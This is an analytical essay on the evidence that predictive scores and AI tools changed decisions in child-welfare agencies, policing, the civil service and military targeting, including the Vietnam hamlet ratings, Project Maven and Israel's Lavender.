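A county campaign against racial disparities during the same period could have produced the same result. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not rule this out for investigations because they had no comparison group, since staff investigate every abuse report with or without the tool. For removals from home, they could compare neglect reports with abuse reports. The racial gap in removals shrank by 1.7 points more among neglect reports, which is about half of the original gap, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar estimate of 1.9 points, which makes a general campaign a less likely explanation.

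The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year Allegheny County adopted the tool, then partly widened again. It stayed smaller only among the highest-risk reports, where the default applied and ignoring the score required a supervisor's approval. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could ignore the score with almost no consequence, and its influence faded. Allegheny is only one county, but its results suggest that the rule for overriding a score may matter more than the score itself.

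Another study of child-welfare call workers, which Talking Machines summarises, found that introducing a tool had no effect on disparities. A technical glitch had produced some wrong scores, and the study found that workers were less likely to follow these. An independent replication of the more favourable result would be especially useful because Vaithianathan led the team that built the Allegheny tool.

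#### The randomised trials

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate, and chance determined whether they could see a family's score. When they could see it, they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

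Children whose scores the teams could see went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.03 fewer per child (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had specified only the six outcomes in advance, not the index. The evidence that children were safer is therefore encouraging but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills found no significant effect on new reports or removals, although the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect on removals.

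The score did not lead the teams to investigate more families, or make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But among families with the score, the teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that the score summarised a family's history, so the workers could focus more on what was new in the latest report. If this is right, a researcher who measured only how often officials followed the algorithm would have concluded that it made no difference.

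*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. These officials therefore acted more in line with the score than those in Colorado did, perhaps because they used it at a different stage.

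The trials are much better evidence than the Allegheny study that seeing a score changes what happens to a family, but the Allegheny study covers a whole agency for three years after adoption, including the default rule. Its findings depend on the assumption that the racial gap would otherwise have stayed the same. All three studies found changes in individual decisions, but none found that an agency had moved its staff to different work. The default rule did change Allegheny County's policy on who may close a case, but the county introduced the rule along with the tool.

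### Police patrols

In *Crime Is Terribly Revealing* (2020), the economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni studied robberies of businesses in Milan, where two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, share the patrols. Only the Polizia had software that linked robberies by the same offenders and predicted where and when they would strike next. The two forces rotated between parts of the city on a fixed schedule, so it was close to random which force was on duty where a robbery happened.

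The Polizia solved a larger share of robberies. To test whether they were simply the better force, Mastrobuoni looked at the first robbery in each series, when the software had no earlier robbery to learn from. The Polizia had no advantage on first robberies, but they did on later ones by the same offenders. This is a good placebo test because better detectives or faster cars should have helped with first robberies too.

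The rotation can't show how much the software reduced crime, because when the Polizia arrest a robber, that person also stops robbing shops during the Carabinieri's shifts. Robberies fell when the software arrived, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The software changed where patrols went within a shift, which is a small reallocation of staff on the ladder. The Polizia kept the same sectors, rotation and aim of catching robbers.

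George Mohler and colleagues published a randomised test of predictive policing in 2015. Each day, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a map of likely crime locations, chosen at random from one made by an algorithm and one made by the department's analysts. Across this trial and a similar one in the English county of Kent, the algorithm correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that used the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that used the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

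The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would be, because it comes from relating crime to how long officers spent in the marked areas, which the officers partly chose themselves. Several of the researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. The department sent patrols to small areas on a map on both kinds of day, so the trial compared two ways of carrying out the same strategy. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and its police chief cited the budget.

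### AI assistants in government offices

Governments have used generative AI largely as an office assistant, and their trials mostly measure time saved. In late 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. An Australian trial with more than 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024 also relied mainly on participants' own reports.

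The Department for Work and Pensions used a better design. It reached its estimate of 19 minutes a day by comparing users with staff who had no licence, adjusting for differences between them. But it did not allocate licences at random, so keener or quicker staff may have been more likely to get them. The Department for Business and Trade, whose main evaluation had no counterfactual, also set some staff the same tasks with and without Copilot. Those who had it wrote summaries and emails a little faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well.

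All of this evidence is about faster tasks. The trials could also have looked for changes in strategy. If 20,000 people really save 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour working day, the time adds up to the work of about 1,200 full-time staff. A department that had changed its strategy might have moved those posts to other work or stopped filling them, and its staffing records would show it. The trials instead asked users how they felt about the tool and how long their tasks took. The best work of 2025 and 2026 on how software changes officials' decisions about the public is still about predictive scores.

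### Why so few changes of strategy?

A judge or a social worker can't rewrite an agency's purpose, and statute sets many of its rules. Capacity is often fixed too. Grimon and Mills suggest that legal, financial and time limits kept the number of investigations steady in Colorado, so a better score could change which families got a visit but not how many. The most direct evidence against a change in strategy is that the scores' influence faded in Kentucky and Virginia, because a change has to last to count as strategy. Kentucky's case is a little less clear because the state stopped using the 2011 checklist in mid-2013, so some of the fading may be due to its replacement.

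In Kentucky, Virginia and New Jersey, the change of strategy also came before the tool. Legislators had already decided to jail fewer people, or different people, and they chose a scoring tool to help do it. A study that starts when the tool arrives takes that decision as given.

But these studies were also poorly placed to find a change of strategy. Like the lottery among a bank's financial advisers, each would miss a change that affected both of its groups equally:

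| Study | Groups compared | A change that would cancel out |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones | Judges become more lenient towards everyone |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Offenders eligible for the score with ineligible ones | Judges give more weight to risk in every sentence |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Reports involving Black children with those involving White children | The county investigates both groups more often |
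| Grimon and Mills | Families whose score the team could see with other families | Teams adopt new habits and use them for every family |

Some of these possibilities can be tested. Grimon and Mills looked for signs that workers had learned from the score and begun treating the comparison families differently. They found none, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Albright's data show no jump in lenient bail for high-risk defendants when the law took effect. None of these studies examined the agencies' budgets, job descriptions or organisation charts.

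The evidence suggests that advisory scores changed individual decisions in agencies modestly and often temporarily. It doesn't show that algorithms leave agencies' strategies unchanged. Robodebt is a counterexample, and it took a public inquiry with access to internal papers to establish what had happened.

Child protection would be a good place to look next. Counties have adopted screening tools at different times, and many never have. A researcher could track counties for five years or more and compare how they divide their budgets between investigating families and helping them, how many screeners they employ, and which decisions need a supervisor's signature. The study would have few adopters, so it could detect only large changes. Minutes and budget papers from the counties that changed most could then help show whether the tool, a new director or a new law came first.

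## Has AI changed how armed forces fight?

The claim that AI has changed how armed forces fight can mean that AI made targeting faster, changed which operations commanders chose, or changed strategy or doctrine. There is fairly good public evidence that targeting has become faster. The evidence for the other two claims is much weaker, and the best study of how a computer changed military decisions is about a war that ended half a century ago.

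### A rounding rule in Vietnam

From July 1969, American advisers in South Vietnam answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a rating from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners considered this rating, along with factors such as enemy movements, when deciding where to send bombers. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) studied the effects of the bombing by using the way the computer rounded its scores.

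The program used Bayes' rule and probabilities that officers had estimated to score each hamlet from 1 to 5 on 19 topics. It didn't learn from data, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense. It rounded each score to the nearest whole number, then combined the rounded scores into one rating. A hamlet that scored 4.4999 on a topic got a 4, while one that scored 4.5001 got a 5. Two almost identical hamlets could therefore get different ratings, and planners never saw how close the scores had been. The computer didn't save the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the original answers and probability tables. This let them use a regression discontinuity design to compare hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above one.

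Their measure of bombing is the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near a populated area:

| When the strikes took place | Extra months with strikes just below a threshold | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter before the rating | −0.1 points | 1.8 |
| The quarter that the rating covered | 1.1 points | 1.1 |
| The next quarter | 5.4 points | 1.4 |
| The next quarter, after ratings from the 1969 trial | −1.6 points | 1.9 |

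The average in the next quarter was 28%, so a slightly lower score increased bombing by about a fifth. The last row is a placebo test using the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated ratings but nobody sent them to planners. The gap did not appear. The ratings had no detectable effect on where ground troops operated, so Dell and Querubin attribute the gap mainly to air strikes.

This is strong evidence that a score changed which places a military attacked, but not that it changed the military's strategy. Corps commanders planned most strikes within a quota, so a strike on one hamlet may have replaced a strike on another. Comparing hamlets also couldn't show whether the total number of strikes changed. The heavy use of firepower began before the ratings and varied for reasons unrelated to them. The marines put small units in villages and built schools, while the army relied on search-and-destroy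 raids. Dell and Querubin trace this difference to the histories of the two services.

The study's main result uses the rounding as an instrument to estimate the effects of bombing. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 38%. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. These estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of the rating, since planners with good intelligence about a target would have struck it whatever its rating.

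Bombing also made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next rating and led to more bombing. An accident of rounding could therefore affect a hamlet until the Americans withdrew, even though no one chose that pattern.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps practised finding, choosing and striking targets in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its team of 20 people, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

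If performance really was the same, the comparison shows a saving in staff, not time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) misreports it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed. The teams also differed in many other ways. One was fighting a war, and the other was in an exercise that developers used to improve the software every 90 days. The newer team had direct access to satellite images and a digital system for getting requests approved, which might have saved hundreds of staff even without any image recognition.

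Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If software had done all the gathering, the same staff could have analysed about 33 times as much (1 ÷ 0.03). On Cukor's rough figures, the rest of the hundredfold saving must come from something else, such as software doing some of the analysis or the differences between an exercise and a war.

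In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that the saving came from dividing mental work differently between people and machines, not just from speeding up the old process. If so, Maven changed how the corps organises its work. But the comparison is between two different organisations, so it doesn't show that the Army moved 1,980 people to other jobs.

Performance may not have been equal in every respect either. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the corps's 2024 evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These are the latest public figures. Analysts are supposed to check Maven's labels, so the two together may do better than Maven alone.

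A fairer test would give two teams the same data and digital system, choose at random which team also gets the AI, and compare their speed and mistakes.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry describe the pace as more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first comparison implies a baseline of about 100 targets a day, and the second implies nearly 500. Measuring Maven's effect would require an estimate of how many targets the same forces would have struck in the same war without it, which neither baseline provides.

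Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, wrote on March 11 that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. By then those forces had struck 5,500 targets, according to an update from Cooper that CSET cites. That is about 460 a day. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. Because a single target can take several strikes, the campaign probably hit fewer than 340 targets a day.

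The pace therefore fell after the first day, although the forces still had Maven. Kane and Chaudhry also report a claim that Maven has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets a day. If Maven could handle many more targets than the military struck, its speed did not limit the pace of strikes for most of the campaign. The limit was more likely the supply of aircraft and munitions, or the number of targets worth striking.

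Target lists prepared in advance could also explain the fast first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes how American intelligence staff build databases of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike, which planners then use to draw up a war plan. A military with a long target list ready can strike quickly even if its software is slow. Maven may have helped compile the list, in which case AI affected the first day through work that staff did months earlier.

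| Rival cause | How it could increase the number of targets struck | What would help to separate it from Maven |
|---|---|---|
| War aims | A government that wants to destroy another country's armed forces needs more strikes than one that wants to punish a single attack | War plans from before commanders had Maven |
| Forces available | More aircraft and missiles allow more strikes a day | Records of whether approved targets waited for aircraft, or aircraft waited for targets |
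| Earlier target lists | Staff may have chosen the targets long before the war | The date on which each target joined the list, and what put it there |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders can approve more targets if they accept weaker evidence or more harm to civilians | The share of proposed targets that commanders approved before and after each change in the rules |

It can be hard to establish what AI did even in a single strike. On the first day, an American missile apparently hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Some early reports blamed Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used. But the school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and the targeting data seem to have been about ten years out of date. Forecast International suggests that the speed of targeting overwhelmed the checks, but admits that this is somewhat speculative.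 A slower staff working from the same database might have made the same mistake. To find out if speed was to blame, an investigator would need to know whether the older procedure required a look at recent images, and whether anyone skipped that step to save time.

No public evidence shows that Maven changed the decision to attack Iran or the aims of the war. Forecast International cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who argued that the campaign showed "operational excellence" but lacked a mechanism connecting the targets to the war's aims. If Joshi is right, the campaign is an example of faster targeting without a change of strategy.

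### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

The Israeli army has used several AI tools in Gaza, including Gospel, which recommends targets, and Lavender, which estimates how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. According to NZ Herald, a former military leader who worked on the systems said software had compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. This supports the claim that AI speeds up targeting, though the source helped build the tools.

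Critics say that human control became a formality. Kane and Chaudhry summarise an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people, that officers put its error rate at about 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that error rate, Lavender would have wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The army disputes parts of this account, and This Is Beirut reports its position that the tools assist decisions and a human validates every strike. Defenders of Gospel add that commanders may disregard its recommendations, according to AFCEA.

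These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a human can validate a strike in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried reviews were probably wrong. In their view, how the army used Lavender reflected how much confidence human commanders required before approving a target, so the army's rules of engagement were responsible.

Looser approval rules could explain much of the increase in strikes, but their effect is difficult to separate from the software's because the two multiply each other. Suppose an army considers 100 possible targets a month and approves 20% of them. Software then raises the number of candidates to 500, and a new rule raises the approval rate to 60%:

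| Strikes a month | Strict rule (20% approved) | Loose rule (60% approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software (100 candidates) | 20 | 60 |
| With the software (500 candidates) | 100 | 300 |

Strikes rise by 280. The software alone would have added 80, and the looser rule alone 40. The other 160 required the two together, as with the tax office's ten branch closures.

Why commanders loosened the rule also matters. They might have done so because of the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel, in which case they would have loosened it without any software. Or they might have done so because the software produced more candidates than their staff could check under the old rule. The looser rule would then be an effect of AI, which would make it a bad control.

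A researcher with the army's records could test some of this. If commanders changed the required level of confidence while the software stayed the same, comparing the periods before and after each change might show the rule's effect. If commanders used a fixed cut-off on Lavender's score, the researcher could compare people just above and just below it, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlets.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, raises the possibility that AI could remove a practical limit on how many targets armies attack. The laws of war don't require armies to attack every lawful target, and armies have held back partly because they couldn't find or strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. An army that began to strike every lawful target it could find would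 have changed its strategy in practice, even if its doctrine stayed the same. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and calls it a "major open question" whether states at war would cause much less destruction without such software.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Experiments can at least test how people respond to a machine's recommendation. The usual fear is automation bias, which means relying too much on a computer's advice. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice because it comes from a computer.

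For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when the participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

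This is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, though people may be more careful in a study than after many decisions on a night shift. It doesn't show that the software reduces the number of strikes, because the experiments compared sources of advice and did not test the effect of receiving more of it. For example, if commanders approved 60% of 100 recommendations from human analysts, they would order 60 strikes. If they approved only 40% of 500 recommendations from software, they would order 200.

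Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. The cadets had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public.

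Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of 516 trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the 516 seem to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four-ninths of those rounds, which gives about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9).

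The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. What an army tells its officers about a tool's reliability may therefore influence them more than whether the tool is a machine.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched videos and had to decide whether to shoot. Labels that imitated AI had no significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects, and the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong.

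### Signs of a new strategy or doctrine

Funding is the strongest sign of a strategic change in the United States. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 financial year. Maven had 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it has since grown to about 80,000, assuming its main contractor, Palantir, is right that the number doubles every six months.

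This is a lasting commitment of resources, but much of it is wider adoption of Maven, which can't also count as a result of adoption. Feinberg's memo called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. But the Pentagon has been trying to connect them since 2019, before the XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven, so that goal can't be a result of the corps's success with it.

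Written doctrine has changed little. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were only proposing that AI might shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. Targeting doctrine still requires staff to positively identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians and get legal advice before a commander approves a strike.

But armed forces can deploy AI before they rewrite their manuals. India, for example, deployed an AI air-defence system in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it (Kreps 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). It would be better evidence of a strategic change if an army abolished a layer of headquarters, or let junior officers approve strikes, because its software made this possible.

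### Could the loss of Claude serve as a natural experiment?

Maven used Anthropic's Claude for its language-model functions, such as answering analysts' questions in plain English. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump also gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these decisions took a tool away from people who had not chosen to give it up.

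Unlike the Italians, they did not lose it on a clear date. American forces reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran, which began immediately after the designation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation on March 26. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California ruled against one version of the designation in August, and an appeals court upheld another in September.

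The military could also replace Claude. On May 1, the Pentagon went from allowing one AI supplier on its most secret networks to allowing eight. If a unit switched from Claude to a rival model, comparing the unit before and after would measure the difference between the two models, not the effect of having AI. Maven's image recognition didn't depend on Claude. Forecast International regards Claude as a late and dispensable addition to Maven, whereas an official cited by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Suddenly losing Claude without a replacement could have settled that disagreement.

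The timing of the designation was far from random, because the government that made it was about to start a war. The number of targets would have risen sharply in March whatever happened to Claude. The dispute was also about how freely the military could use AI, so a change in policy on that question could have affected both which supplier it chose and how it conducted operations.

A better design would compare headquarters that had relied heavily on Claude with those that had barely used it. The comparison would be even more convincing if technicians removed Claude from one headquarters at a time, in an order based on network maintenance rather than each headquarters' needs. Even then, as with Italy's short ban, it would show more about speed than about strategy.

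### Secrecy and missing records

Secrecy makes public evidence about military AI both scarcer and less representative. Officials can publicise a system's successes and keep its failures classified. The commanders, software vendors and opponents of a war who speak publicly about military AI often have an interest in making it look good or bad.

Some of the evidence may not exist, even in classified records. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. The Pentagon's independent testing office lost about half its staff in May 2025. In Israel, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the army had derived its intelligence, according to NZ Herald. A historian could therefore read everything those leaders read and still not know whether AI had influenced them.

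To test whether AI made targeting faster, researchers would need the times at which staff detected, approved and struck similar targets with and without the software. They would also need staff numbers and later checks of accuracy. Kreps says every AI-assisted recommendation should include the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence.

To test whether AI changed which operations commanders chose, researchers would also need the recommendations that commanders rejected and the approval rules in force on each date. The most useful record would be the targets staff chose before they saw the software's recommendations, because it would show what they would have picked without it.

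To test whether AI changed strategy, researchers need dated drafts of war plans, and staffing and budget records, that show what commanders intended before they saw what the software could do. Such records can easily be lost. Dell and Querubin could study Vietnam only because a lawsuit involving IBM had preserved the computer tapes, which probably wouldn't have survived otherwise.
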